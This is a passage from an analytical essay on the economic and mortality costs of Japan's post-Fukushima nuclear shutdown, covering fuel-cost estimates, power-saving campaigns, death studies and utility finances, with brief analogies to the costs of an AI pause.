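The FY2013 estimate of ¥3.6 trillion became a standard argument for restarting reactors. The Japan Renewable Energy Foundation (JREF), which campaigns for renewable energy and later became the Renewable Energy Institute, disputed the figure in *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014). It pointed out that fossil-fuel generation had risen about 30% less than METI assumed because people were using less electricity. Counting only the actual increase reduced the estimate to ¥2.4 trillion. JREF also argued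 that the shutdown had not caused the weak yen or the rise in gas prices, and excluding their effects reduced the estimate to ¥1.6 trillion.

The three figures answer different questions:

| Question about FY2013 | Answer (¥ trillion) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to generate the reactors' usual output from fossil fuels? | 3.6 | METI |
| What did the additional fossil-fuel generation that took place cost? | 2.4 | JREF |
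| What would that additional generation have cost at FY2010 prices? | 1.6 | JREF |

METI had already heard this objection in October 2013, when a committee member named Tatsumi asked whether the ¥3.6 trillion estimate took power saving into account. Kishi, a METI official, replied that the estimate covered only the direct effect of replacing reactors with fossil-fuel plants, and that it was hard to say whether the shutdown had caused people to save power. METI had separately calculated that power saving cut the FY2012 fuel bill by about ¥540 billion, but it did not subtract this from its estimate for that year. Doing so would have lowered the estimate from ¥3.1 trillion to about ¥2.6 trillion.

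The METI minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, acknowledged in parliament in March 2014 that the ministry's estimate included price rises. In a breakdown published later, METI attributed ¥2.1 trillion of the ¥3.4 trillion for FY2014 to the quantity of fuel, ¥0.7 trillion to the weaker yen and ¥0.6 trillion to higher fuel prices.

Whether METI or JREF treats power saving correctly depends on how much electricity people would have saved if the reactors had kept running. If they would have saved just as much, each kWh from a reactor would have replaced a kWh from a fossil-fuel plant, and METI's method is correct. If they saved only because the reactors were off, demand would otherwise have been higher, and JREF's method is closer to the truth. The savings were probably a mix of the two. The government asked people to save power because of the shutdown, but efficient equipment was also spreading. Annual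 shipments of LED light fittings rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2014, and some of that increase would have happened anyway. JREF's method also treats the savings as free, although households and companies put effort and money into them.

Current prices are best for deciding whether to restart a reactor, since they determine what the owner would save, but pre-accident prices are better for judging how much of the rise in the fuel bill the shutdown caused. Even then, ¥1.6 trillion may be slightly low, because Japan's extra purchases could have pushed up the world price of gas. According to JAIF, IEEJ's 2016 outlook concluded that restarts might ease pressure on the international market.

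Yoshioka also objected that METI's estimate implied Japan could recover the whole sum by restarting its reactors. The lost output included that of Fukushima Daiichi, which would never run again, and of other plants too old or unpopular to return. Yoshioka put the replacement fuel cost at about ¥2.2 trillion for 2013 and guessed that at most half the reactors could come back, which would save at most ¥1.1 trillion a year. Fifteen of the original 54 have restarted so far, so even that guess was optimistic.

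JREF's successor, the Renewable Energy Institute, went too far in the other direction. *A Comparative Analysis of the Government's Estimate* (2016) forecast a fuel bill of ¥3.3 trillion for FY2016, ¥300 billion less than in FY2010, and presented this as a saving despite the shutdown. But the bill fell because fuel had become cheaper, and it would have fallen further with more reactors running.

Anyone who estimates the cost of an AI pause will face a similar choice. They could count all the computing that stopped, or only the work that users then did another way. The first figure will usually be larger, and people who want the data centers switched back on will probably prefer it.

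### The cost of idling one reactor

In October 2013, METI estimated that restarting a 1 GW reactor would save ¥87.9 billion a year, assuming it generated 6.13 TWh a year, or 70% of its maximum output.

The committee thought the number was reasonable but sensitive to its assumptions. Koinuma, a member from Keidanren, pointed out that a utility would turn off its most expensive plants first, so the first reactors to restart would replace oil. Kishi agreed, but said later restarts would replace cheaper gas, which brought the average close to METI's figure. Akimoto, another member, thought 70% was low for a single working reactor. A reactor that ran for 13 months and then stopped for three would produce 81% of its maximum, which would add about ¥10 billion to the saving.

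The next table applies METI's fuel costs to the same reactor at 70%. The last column subtracts about ¥6 billion for the nuclear fuel the reactor would use.

| Fuel the reactor replaces | Fuel cost per kWh | Fossil fuel saved per year | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, FY2013 | ¥18 | ¥110 billion | ¥104 billion |
| LNG, FY2013 | ¥13 | ¥80 billion | ¥74 billion |
| LNG, FY2015 | ¥8 | ¥49 billion | ¥43 billion |

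A widely quoted rule from IEEJ falls within this range. In their 2016 outlook, Aoshima and colleagues wrote that stopping one nuclear plant for a year in an area that uses about 100 TWh annually raises fossil fuel costs by ¥60 billion and CO2 emissions by 4 million tonnes. They gave the plant's capacity as 1 MW, an obvious misprint for the 1 GW given in World Nuclear News' *Japanese institute sees 19 reactor restarts by March 2018*.

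The ¥60 billion fits METI's data for FY2015. A 1 GW reactor running at 81% of capacity generates 7.1 TWh a year, and METI's mix of replacement fuels cost about ¥8.4 per kWh that year, so replacing the reactor's output cost about ¥60 billion before subtracting the cost of nuclear fuel. The rule therefore applies only when fuel is about as cheap as it was then.

IEEJ also wrote that the average cost of electricity in the area would rise by ¥400 per megawatt-hour (MWh). But ¥60 billion spread over 100 TWh is ¥600 per MWh, or about ¥530 after subtracting the cost of nuclear fuel. IEEJ defines the average cost as fuel, feed-in tariff payments and grid stabilization divided by total generation, but does not explain the difference, so the ¥60 billion is the safer number to use.

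### The fuel shocks of 2022 and 2026

Idling a reactor costs more when the replacement fuel is expensive. By METI's conversion rate, each ¥10,000 rise in the price of a tonne of LNG adds about ¥9 billion a year to the cost of idling a 1 GW reactor, if gas replaces its output.

Dependence on LNG also exposed Japan to shortages. In January 2021, heavy snow and disrupted LNG deliveries left the country critically short of power, and the energy minister called the situation "touch-and-go", according to the World Nuclear Association.

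Gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The prime minister announced that Japan would speed up the restart of nine reactors by that winter and seven more by the summer of 2023. Ten reactors had already restarted under the new safety rules by then, so the nine were presumably among them and only temporarily offline. Japan missed both targets. Only two reactors restarted for the first time since the shutdown in 2023, neither until the summer deadline had nearly passed. Expensive gas made restarts more valuable, but operators still had to finish safety work and get governors' approval.

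The timing was better in 2026. By June, Japan was relying on the newly restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 during what *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan’s radioactive waste plans* (Yamaguchi, 2026) called a "global oil crisis". The timing was mostly luck, because TEPCO had applied to restart the unit in 2013. Oil generated only 3% of Japan's electricity in 2023, so an oil crisis probably affects power costs mainly through LNG contracts tied to the oil price.

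Japan relies less on fossil fuels for electricity than it did in the years just after the accident. *Nuclear Energy Policy and Challenges in Japan* (Kimura, 2026) reports that they now supply around 60% of the country's electricity, which is close to the share before the accident. Renewables have contributed more to this decline than nuclear power has, with their share of electricity growing by about 12 percentage points since FY2013 and the nuclear share by about 8.

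EIA estimates that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 will generate about 9.5 TWh a year and could replace 1.3 million tonnes of LNG. The data firm Kpler expected Japan's LNG imports to fall by 4 million tonnes in 2026, to 62 million, largely because of nuclear power, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s TEPCO Restarts Nuclear Reactor for First Time Since Fukushima Disaster in 2011* (2026). Even a full year of the reactor's output would account for only a third of that fall. Japan imported 85 million tonnes in 2015, when the first reactors restarted. If all the nuclear electricity added between 2015 and 2024 replaced gas, it saved about 11 million tonnes of LNG a year, a little over half of the fall in imports between 2015 and 2025.

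## Higher prices, power saving and deaths

Japan made up for part of the lost nuclear electricity by using less. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that during the power-saving campaigns of 2011 to 2015 the country used about 84 TWh a year less than it otherwise would have. That is 29% of what the reactors generated in FY2010. People cut back partly because electricity cost more and partly because the government asked them to. Economists have since linked both kinds of saving to thousands of deaths.

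### Limits on large users and targets for regions

In the summer of 2011, the government required large customers around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak consumption by 15% from the previous summer's level. The rule covered contracts of more than 500 kilowatts, far beyond what any household uses. Households had the same target, but it was voluntary, according to Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (2017).

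METI then set regional power-saving targets each summer from the expected gap between supply and demand. Only three regions had one in 2011, but almost all did in 2012. The average target over five years was 8.2%. Kansai, which had depended heavily on reactors, averaged 10% and Chubu 3.4%, while Okinawa, which had no reactors, never had a target. The government revised the targets when Ohi restarted in July 2012. By 2016 it no longer asked anyone to save power, according to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*.

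The campaign mainly targeted air conditioning, which accounted for about half of household electricity use in summer. From 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, the government wanted people to use fans if possible and otherwise set their air conditioners at 28°C. It also suggested turning refrigerators down to medium and putting heated toilet seats on a power-saving setting, which would save a household about 1%.

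Many people followed the advice. In a survey of the Tokyo area that He and Tanaka cite, 95% of respondents knew about the campaign and 71% had set their air conditioners to a higher temperature. Kim and colleagues cite another survey, in which households in TEPCO's area cut their air conditioner use by 25%, to 6.4 hours a day, and raised the temperature setting by 1.2°C, to 27.4°C. Only 4% had bought a more efficient unit. After adjusting for the weather, household electricity use that summer fell by 18% in the northeast and 11% in TEPCO's area, so the average Tokyo household missed its target.

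The effect on business is harder to measure. He and Tanaka compared economic output per person across prefectures with different power-saving targets. An average target was associated with a 0.4% fall in output, which was not statistically significant. But 0.4% of Japan's GDP was about ¥2 trillion a year, so the result does not rule out a loss almost as large as the cost of replacement fuel in FY2011. Output also doesn't reflect all the harm the limits caused. A carmaker that moved production from Thursdays to Saturdays could build as many cars as before, but its employees had to work on weekends.

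### Slow price rises

Household electricity prices rose slowly because METI had to approve any change in the regulated rates, and it expected utilities to cut their own costs first. The government also feared a public backlash. The regulated rates took about two years to change, but eight of the ten utilities eventually raised them.

The increases differed greatly by region. The figures in the table come from Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*.

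| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

How much a region's electricity prices rose depended on the replacement fuel as well as on how much nuclear power it lost. Shikoku had relied on reactors about as much as Hokkaido, but its prices rose less because it switched mostly to coal, while Hokkaido burned more oil.

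Okinawa's 14% gives a rough idea of how much prices would have risen without the shutdown. Fuel was becoming more expensive everywhere, and bills included a growing surcharge for renewable energy. He and Tanaka attribute 45% of the national price rise to the regulated rates, 35% to the cost of imported fuel and 20% to the renewable surcharge. They consider the last two unrelated to the accident, but the fuel portion was probably somewhat related, since a utility that had replaced its reactors with gas was more exposed to the price of gas.

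Higher prices explain less than half of the power saving. Summer prices rose by about 17%, while consumption per person fell 14% below the level that He and Tanaka predicted from earlier patterns. For prices to explain the whole fall, each 1% increase would have had to reduce consumption by 0.85%, but earlier studies had mostly found reductions of 0.1 to 0.4%. He and Tanaka conclude that prices account for 10 to 30% of the summer fall, although the highest estimate of price response they list would raise that share to 46%. Prices explain a larger share of the fall in winter, when there was less campaigning and consumption fell by only 6%.

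### Deaths in cold weather

Neidell and colleagues studied the effect of prices on deaths in 20 large cities and central Tokyo from 2007 to 2014. Utilities raised prices on different dates and by different amounts, which allowed comparisons between cities. The analysis had three steps:

1. They measured how households responded to price changes. A 10% rise reduced electricity consumption by about 3% two months later, after people had seen their bills.
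2. They compared unusually cold or hot months with normal ones in the same city. An extra day below freezing increased that month's deaths by about 0.7%. Heat had no clear effect, which they attribute to air conditioning in more than 90% of homes.
3. They tested whether extreme temperatures killed more people when electricity was expensive. This was true below 0°C, but they found no clear effect at other temperatures.

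From these results, they estimated that higher prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities had 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean over 4,500 deaths.

The method assumes that price rises did not coincide with something else that made cold weather deadlier in the same cities. That is plausible, because the dates depended on METI's approvals. The number of deaths is less certain than the link between prices and deaths, partly because few of the people studied lived anywhere very cold. Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the sample, had about 2,000 hours a year below freezing, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region's cities and 31 in Kansai's. It accounts for roughly 1.9 million of the sample's 35 million people but, by a rough calculation, well over half of their total exposure to freezing temperatures.

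Homes in Hokkaido are also more likely to use kerosene or gas for heating, so expensive electricity should do less harm there. The link between prices and deaths remains without Hokkaido in the data, but much of the estimated death toll comes from Hokkaido, where the paper's explanation fits least well.

The total has two other errors, which may roughly cancel out. First, the paper multiplies the effect by each year's new price rise, which averaged 5.8%, but a household in 2014 was still paying for the increases of 2012 and 2013. Counting those could more than double the total. The second error makes the total too high, because the shutdown did not cause the whole price rise, as Okinawa's bills show.

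### Deaths in hot weather

He and Tanaka studied the whole campaign, including the price rises, using regional saving targets to measure how hard people were trying to save power. They had monthly deaths from 2008 to 2015 for 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures, all but the three most damaged by the earthquake and tsunami. They estimated how many additional deaths followed a hot or cold day in each prefecture, and whether that number grew with the target.

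Power saving increased deaths, especially in the heat. A day with an average temperature above 30°C led to about 0.09 additional deaths per 100,000 people over three months with no power-saving target, and about 0.25 with the average target of 8.2%. Power saving caused an estimated 7,710 premature deaths a year, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. About 60% of these deaths came in summer, and the effects were clear only among people over 65.

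Few of these deaths occurred in extreme heat, although the paper emphasizes it. Days between 25 and 30°C became only slightly more dangerous, but the average person experienced about 55 of them a year, compared with about three above 30°C. Multiplying those days by the paper's estimates for older people suggests that the milder days caused about nine-tenths of the heat deaths.

Other data support the explanation. Where targets were higher, people bought more fans and fewer homes had air conditioners. Power saving also led to about 6,300 more ambulance trips a year for heatstroke, a 21% increase. Younger adults made up half of these patients, but they usually recovered. Higher targets were not associated with fewer doctors or nurses or with dirtier air, any of which might otherwise have explained the deaths.

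The method assumes that, without the campaign, the danger of hot days would have changed in the same way in regions with high and low targets. There was no sign that the trends differed before 2011.

Some of these deaths may have been avoidable even with the reactors off. He told the news outlet Context that when drought has reduced China's hydropower, the country has restricted electricity for industry rather than households, which hurts companies but protects people. Japan also restricted large users in 2011, but it asked older people in hot homes to use less air conditioning as well.

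### Conflicting evidence on heat

The two research teams disagree about heat mainly because they measured different things. Neidell and colleagues looked only at prices, which hardly affected people's summer consumption. He and Tanaka included the power-saving campaign, which affected it much more. Location may also matter, since He and Tanaka found more harm in poorer prefectures, while Neidell and colleagues studied only large cities, which are probably richer than average.

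Kim and colleagues present a more serious challenge. They compared deaths in the warm months of 2008 to 2010 with deaths in the warm months of 2011 and 2012. In the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use by more than 10%, deaths rose by 17% on the hottest 1% of days before the earthquake, but by only 6% afterward. The increase on such days changed little in the other 32 prefectures. In Tokyo, heat was no deadlier on days when people saved more electricity.

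Heat therefore became less dangerous where people saved the most power. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatstroke warnings that accompanied the power-saving campaign may have protected people. The warnings included advice to drink enough water, wear hats and hang blinds.

The results might still be compatible, because He and Tanaka found the largest effects among older people in 2013 to 2015, after Kim and colleagues' data end. People may have paid attention to the heat warnings at first, then forgotten them but kept their air conditioners off. That is a guess, and it would be odd for a campaign to do the most harm after the worst of the emergency had passed. The estimate of 7,710 deaths a year should be treated with caution.

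The evidence about cold is more consistent. Both mortality studies found that cold became more dangerous, though their estimates of how much differ. About 3,000 of the deaths per year in He and Tanaka's estimate occurred outside summer, compared with a little over 1,100 a year in Neidell and colleagues' nationwide estimate.

Adding the two totals would count some deaths twice. He and Tanaka's estimate already includes deaths in cold weather. It also includes at least some of the effect of higher prices, because prices often rose most in the regions with high power-saving targets. Neither total measures the effect of idling reactors alone. In 2011, for example, Tokyo's target also reflected the loss of thermal power stations in the earthquake.

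### Did the shutdown kill more people than the accident?

In a 2019 summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi wrote that their estimates suggested the end of nuclear generation had "caused more harm than good". The claim soon reached the press, for example in the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). The three researchers also wrote in the abstract of a 2019 working paper that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They dropped this from the abstract of the 2021 version but kept the comparison in the introduction.

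Pollution from the replacement fuel also counts against the shutdown. Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (2019), estimate that it caused 2,300 deaths from 2011 to 2017 (range about 1,150 to 3,000). They assumed 12 deaths for each additional TWh from coal and 0.77 for each additional TWh from gas. Coal supplied a fifth of the additional electricity they counted but caused about four-fifths of the deaths. They left out oil, so the true number may be higher.

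Japan's heavy use of gas kept this toll fairly low. Germany replaced its reactors mostly with coal, and NucNet's *Policy said to be leading to increased pollution from coal-fired power plants* reports an estimate of more than 1,000 additional deaths a year there. Kharecha and Sato also estimate that Japan could have prevented 21,000 deaths by cutting coal power instead of nuclear power, but most of those deaths would have occurred even if both the reactors and the coal plants had kept running.

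| Cause of death | Estimated deaths | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident | 130 | Projected total | Neidell and colleagues, citing an earlier study |
| Evacuation after the accident | 1,232 | To March 2015 | Neidell and colleagues, citing Tokyo Shimbun |
| Higher prices, in cold weather, 21 cities | 1,280 | 2011–2014 | Neidell and colleagues |
| Higher prices, in cold weather, nationwide | Over 4,500 | 2011–2014 | Neidell and colleagues |
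| Power saving, in heat and cold | 7,710 a year | 2011–2015 | He and Tanaka |
| Pollution from additional coal and gas | 2,300 | 2011–2017 | Kharecha and Sato |

The table puts the accident's toll at 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the nationwide estimate. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* reports that 1,280 is the higher number, but it compares that figure only with the evacuation deaths. The count of evacuation deaths was still rising, and had reached 1,368 by March 2016.

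Some estimates of the accident's toll are higher. *Perinatal mortality after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Körblein, 2022) estimates that 590 more babies than expected died around the time of birth in 12 prefectures near the plant from 2012 to 2019, with an uncertainty range of 165 to 1,226. The study compares whole regions, so it cannot show that radiation caused the deaths.

Even with those deaths included, the nationwide estimate of cold-weather deaths from the shutdown is more than twice the accident's toll. The shutdown probably killed more people than the accident, but the numbers are so uncertain that this is far from proven.

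This still would not show that the shutdown was a mistake. The benefit of idling the other reactors was a lower risk of another accident. The comparison leaves that out and instead counts deaths Fukushima had already caused, which the shutdown could not prevent. If Fukushima had killed 100,000 people, the shutdown would look excellent by this method, even if the remaining reactors were no more dangerous.

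If the shutdown caused 4,500 deaths in four years, it would have had to prevent about three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in that time to save as many lives. Japan had experienced one in 45 years of commercial nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues acknowledge that radiation from another accident could kill more people than Fukushima's did. But even if an accident would have killed 100,000 people, the shutdown would have had to lower its probability by 4.5 percentage points over four years to offset the 4,500 deaths. Unless the reactors were extremely dangerous, the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented during those years.

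Nuclear accidents also cause harm other than deaths. Fukushima contaminated farmland and fisheries and displaced tens of thousands of people for years. And if the safety work done during the shutdown makes the restarted reactors safer for decades, some of the benefit is still to come. But the utilities could have done part of that work without idling every reactor for so long, so only some of that benefit can be attributed to the shutdown.

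An AI pause would raise a more extreme version of the same problem. Its supporters fear a catastrophe that could kill far more people than any nuclear accident, so even a small reduction in its probability could outweigh thousands of deaths. But AI has no equivalent of nuclear power's 45 years of operating experience from which to estimate that probability. The deaths a pause caused, for example by taking AI tools away from hospitals, might also be hard to see at the time. In Japan, the first of these two estimates of deaths from higher prices and power saving appeared in 2019, eight years after the accident.

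## How the utilities paid for plants that earned nothing

Switching off a reactor saves its owner little. Before the accident, the nine nuclear utilities and Japan Atomic Power, a company that sells them electricity wholesale, spent about ¥2 trillion a year on nuclear power. From FY2011 to FY2019, when they ran few reactors and sometimes none, they still spent about ¥1.7 trillion a year. These figures come from *何も生み出さなかった10兆円* ("Ten trillion yen that produced nothing"; Matsukubo 2020), an analysis of the companies' accounts published by the antinuclear group CNIC. Most of the 15% saving came from using less nuclear fuel and setting aside less money for reprocessing it.

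The utilities had to cover these costs and buy fossil fuel to replace the missing electricity. They lost about ¥3.2 trillion in two years.

### The cost of upkeep

In 2013, METI estimated that the nine utilities needed ¥1.2 trillion a year to maintain their idle reactors, or roughly ¥25 billion per reactor. Antinuclear lawmakers had asked for the estimate and made it public, The Japan Times reported. The estimate included the cost of staff, whom the companies could not quickly dismiss, and depreciation, the annual charge that spreads the cost of a plant over its life. Depreciation uses no cash that year, because the owner has already paid for the plant, but the owner normally expects to recover that money by selling the plant's electricity.

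Matsukubo estimates higher upkeep than METI does, at ¥1.47 trillion a year from FY2011 to FY2019, up from ¥1.36 trillion before the accident. The estimate includes Japan Atomic Power and a share of each company's interest and head-office costs, which probably explains most of the difference. Upkeep probably rose because the companies were starting to depreciate their new safety equipment.

The "ten trillion yen" in Matsukubo's title is the ¥10.44 trillion that companies spent on nuclear power in years when they generated no nuclear electricity. It leaves out what a company like Kansai spent on its idle reactors once it had restarted another one. But Matsukubo acknowledges that closing the reactors would not have saved the whole sum, because closed reactors cost money too.

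Idling the reactors mainly added the cost of replacement fossil fuel. The utilities would have paid their reactor staff and depreciated their plants even if the reactors had been running, so the total cost of idling should not include upkeep.

### Two years of heavy losses

METI set household rates to cover the costs of an efficiently run utility plus a fair return on its assets. This calculation still included idle reactors, so their upkeep counted as a cost, and customers could also pay a return on the money invested in them. In January 2023, while its application for higher rates was under review, Tohoku Electric reported that its asset base had grown by ¥546 billion since its previous rate increase, largely because of nuclear safety work. It asked for an additional ¥12.4 billion a year as a return on its assets, although none of its reactors had restarted. AI companies have no regulated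 rates, so during an AI pause the cost of idle machines would come out of their own capital from the start.

The rates in force in 2011 were based on reactors supplying much of the electricity. Bills rose automatically when the price of imported fuel rose, but a utility that burned more fuel had to apply for new rates to recover the cost. METI's reviewers reported on TEPCO's application in July 2012 and on those of Kansai and Kyushu in March 2013. By then, most of the damage to the companies' finances had occurred.

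The table combines figures from Asahi Shimbun's *Ministry: With no reactors, 9 utilities to post 2.7-trillion-yen loss* (2012), Power Engineering's *Second nuclear power operator in Japan asks for bailout* (2014), and a table of company accounts from Ritsumeikan University. The FY2012 figure is the two-year loss minus the loss for FY2011.

| Fiscal year | Combined net result of the nine utilities | Source |
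|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Loss of ¥1.5 trillion | Asahi Shimbun |
| 2012 | Loss of about ¥1.7 trillion | Power Engineering; Asahi Shimbun |
| 2013 | Profit of ¥0.1 trillion | Ritsumeikan University |

The nine utilities' combined result for FY2013 includes TEPCO's profit of ¥399 billion. The other eight lost a combined ¥269 billion. Some of the earlier losses came from the accident itself, which TEPCO had to pay for.

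The utilities had built up reserves from past profits for emergencies such as a jump in fuel prices. The reserves fell from ¥3 trillion to ¥2.1 trillion during FY2011, and TEPCO's ran out. METI warned in May 2012 that the whole industry's reserves would be gone by March 2013 if no reactors ran.

By the spring of 2014 the utilities had lost about $60 billion of their market value, according to a Reuters report carried by The Irrawaddy. Their combined losses were $47 billion in the same report, but that is hard to reconcile with its figure of $31 billion for the first two years, since the companies roughly broke even in the third.

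METI's forecasts sometimes overstated individual companies' losses. It projected that Kansai would lose ¥582 billion in FY2012, counting only additional fuel costs and no measures to offset them. Kansai lost a record ¥243 billion, after losing ¥242 billion the year before, according to Energia.gr's *Japan Utilities Likely To Face Nuclear Plant Shutdown Costs* (2013).

### Kyushu Electric's rescue

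Kyushu Electric was in more danger. According to The Japan Times, METI projected that the company would lose ¥448.5 billion in FY2012 and end the year with net assets of ¥308.8 billion. A second loss of that size would have left it with more debts than assets.

Higher electricity revenue helped Kyushu Electric pay for its idle nuclear plants. Its total revenue rose 15.9% to ¥1,791 billion in FY2013, according to its *Annual Report 2014*. The company still lost ¥91 billion, its third annual loss in a row, and equity fell to 8.1% of the parent company's assets, compared with an average of 43% for Japan's top companies.

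A third year of losses was especially serious because, under Japanese banking practice, private banks then found it hard to lend to a company or even refinance its existing loans. Raising prices again was also hard because the METI minister had just warned utilities against further increases.

Kyushu turned to the Development Bank of Japan (DBJ), which the state owns. The DBJ agreed to buy ¥100 billion of preferred shares, which pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Unlike a loan, they count as equity, so they strengthened the company's balance sheet. Kyushu Electric's *Annual Report* gives the terms:

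- The DBJ bought 1,000 shares at ¥100 million each on 1 August 2014.
- Each share paid a dividend of ¥3.5 million a year, or 3.5%.
- Kyushu planned to spend all the money on safety work at its nuclear plants.

In effect, a state bank was helping to pay for the restart. Sendai 1 started up a year later.

Hokkaido Electric received ¥50 billion from the DBJ at about the same time, according to World Nuclear News' *Cash injections to aid Japanese utilities*. It needed the money even more urgently, because it had net assets of only ¥93 billion in March 2014 and had lost ¥64 billion in the previous year. At that rate, it would have been insolvent in about a year and a half.

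Shikoku Electric escaped the three-year problem. It had forecast a third loss, but made a profit of ¥28 billion.

### Banks and the takeover of TEPCO

The banks had their own reasons to keep the utilities solvent. Every nuclear utility except Shikoku had at least one of Japan's three biggest banks among its ten largest shareholders, so in a bankruptcy the banks would have lost their shares as well as their loans.

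TEPCO needed much more help, because it also had to compensate people harmed by the accident. In 2012, the government took a controlling stake to keep it solvent. The nine utilities and Japan Atomic Power lost about ¥1.6 trillion over FY2012 and FY2013, but their combined net assets fell by about ¥0.6 trillion, which suggests that the state put in about ¥1 trillion.

The state still controls TEPCO through shares held by a state-backed fund. The fund has more than half of the votes and could raise this to over two-thirds, according to the business plan it wrote jointly with TEPCO in January 2026. TEPCO has paid no dividend since the accident. In the plan, TEPCO and the fund ask every bank that lends to the company to keep refinancing its loans until at least March 2027.

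The fund has also approved ¥13.5 trillion to cover TEPCO's compensation payments. That is a cost of the accident rather than of idling the other reactors.

### Why owners kept doubtful reactors

The utilities kept old reactors they had little hope of restarting. Under the accounting rules of the time, an idle reactor still counted as an asset, but closing it turned its remaining value into an immediate loss.

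The owner also had to make up any shortfall in the reactor's dismantling fund. Utilities paid into these funds in proportion to the electricity each reactor generated, assuming it would run for 40 years at 76% of capacity. Payments stopped when a reactor was idle, so a long shutdown widened the shortfall.

In June 2012, METI estimated that power companies would lose ¥4.4 trillion if the government closed all 50 remaining reactors that year, according to Nakagawa in *Decommissioning would leave 4 power companies with negative net worth*. This included ¥3.2 trillion in plant and fuel and ¥1.2 trillion in dismantling shortfalls, and came to more than 70% of the companies' net assets. TEPCO, Tohoku, Hokkaido and Japan Atomic Power would all have been insolvent.

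Closing even one reactor could seriously damage a utility's finances. Closing Tsuruga 2 would have cost Japan Atomic Power about ¥100 billion, according to The Japan Times' *Reactor dismantling cost rule may change* (2013). That was more than half of the company's net assets, which were ¥163 billion in March 2014.

A METI panel conceded in January 2015 that the rules gave owners a reason not to close reactors. Closing a reactor meant taking a loss. METI also based regulated rates on three years of expected costs, so a utility that tried to recover the loss would have to charge customers over three years for costs it had planned to recover over a much longer period.

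METI changed the rules in two stages. The table shows how quickly an owner had to record each cost after closing a reactor early.

| Cost | Before October 2013 | From October 2013 | From March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment still needed after closure, such as the containment vessel | Immediately | Over its remaining accounting life | Over its remaining accounting life |
| Equipment used only for generation, such as the turbine | Immediately | Immediately | Over ten years |
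| Nuclear fuel with no other use | Immediately | Immediately | Over ten years |
| Shortfall in the dismantling fund | Immediately | Over up to ten years | Over up to ten years |

The 2013 change also made owners pay a fixed amount into the dismantling fund each year, whether or not the reactor was running. The 2015 change applied only to future closures that resulted from new policies or safety rules, and each one needed the METI minister's approval. Customers would cover the cost through their bills, but the owner could no longer earn a return on the closed plant.

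The second change took effect on 13 March 2015, according to JAIF. Within days, utilities announced they would close five reactors: Mihama 1 and 2, Tsuruga 1, Shimane 1 and Genkai 1. METI had estimated that, without the change, closing a reactor of this age would cause an immediate loss of about ¥21 billion.

The timing suggests that the accounting rules had been holding up closures, but the owners also faced a deadline. Seven reactors would be more than 40 years old by July 2015, and to keep them, their owners had to apply for an extension between April and July. The five that closed were all among these seven. The other two, Takahama 1 and 2, received upgrades and restarted in 2023.

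Matsukubo argues that METI should also have stopped utilities from charging customers for the upkeep of idle reactors. That would have given owners a reason to decide sooner, but it would also have punished the ones waiting for the regulator.

The new rules created another difficulty. The Renewable Energy Institute's *Considering the True Acceleration of Electricity System Reform* (2016) pointed out that an asset is supposed to earn money, which a closed reactor cannot do. METI answered that a closed reactor could still count as an asset as long as customers were certain to pay for it. But from April 2016, households could avoid paying by switching to another supplier.

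METI therefore moved the cost to the fees for using the power grid, which every supplier must pay. The new charge began in FY2020, and customers of companies that never owned a reactor now help pay for closed ones. Supporters argued that everyone had benefited from cheap nuclear power in the past. The Renewable Energy Institute objected that METI could raise grid fees without a vote in parliament.

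*The Plasticity of Accounting for Nuclear Power* (Kanamori, 2020) counts further changes in 2016 and 2018 and concludes that no single way to do these accounts is correct. The Ritsumeikan table supports this. In it, the loss from closing every reactor in March 2014 ranges from ¥1.2 trillion to ¥10.3 trillion, depending on how the companies treated fuel, waste and guarantees. Only Kyushu would have been insolvent at the low end, compared with seven of the nine utilities at the high end.

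### Paying Japan Atomic Power for no electricity

TEPCO and eight other utilities set up Japan Atomic Power to run nuclear plants and sell the output to the utilities. None of its three reactors has run since 2011, and Tokai 2 is the only one with much chance of restarting.

Five utilities have continued to pay Japan Atomic Power Company because their contracts include a basic fee for the upkeep of its reactors, which they owe whether or not they receive any electricity. Japan Press Weekly's *144 billion yen paid to maintain idled reactors from consumers’ pockets* (2013) reports that they paid ¥144 billion for FY2011, when the company generated almost nothing. TEPCO paid ¥46 billion of that and Kansai ¥34 billion. The same outlet's *Japan Atomic Power Company receives 124 billion yen without producing any electricity* (2014) reports another ¥124.2 billion.

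The blog post *Payment for Power Company without Operation* (2024), citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts the total at ¥1.4 trillion after 13 years. That averages about ¥108 billion a year, which is plausible given the earlier payments. The post also cites a report in the Mainichi newspaper that TEPCO paid another ¥140 billion for safety work between FY2021 and FY2023, as an advance on future electricity. Because of the fees, Japan Atomic Power made a small profit of about ¥0.4 billion in FY2013.

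The utilities would have had trouble ending the payments. By March 2014, they had guaranteed ¥961 billion of the debts of Japan Atomic Power and Japan Nuclear Fuel, a company that handles the industry's spent fuel. They also had ¥619 billion invested in the two companies. If they had stopped paying and Japan Atomic Power had failed, they would have owed part of its debt. It was easier to keep paying and pass the fees on to their customers.

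### What a restart is worth

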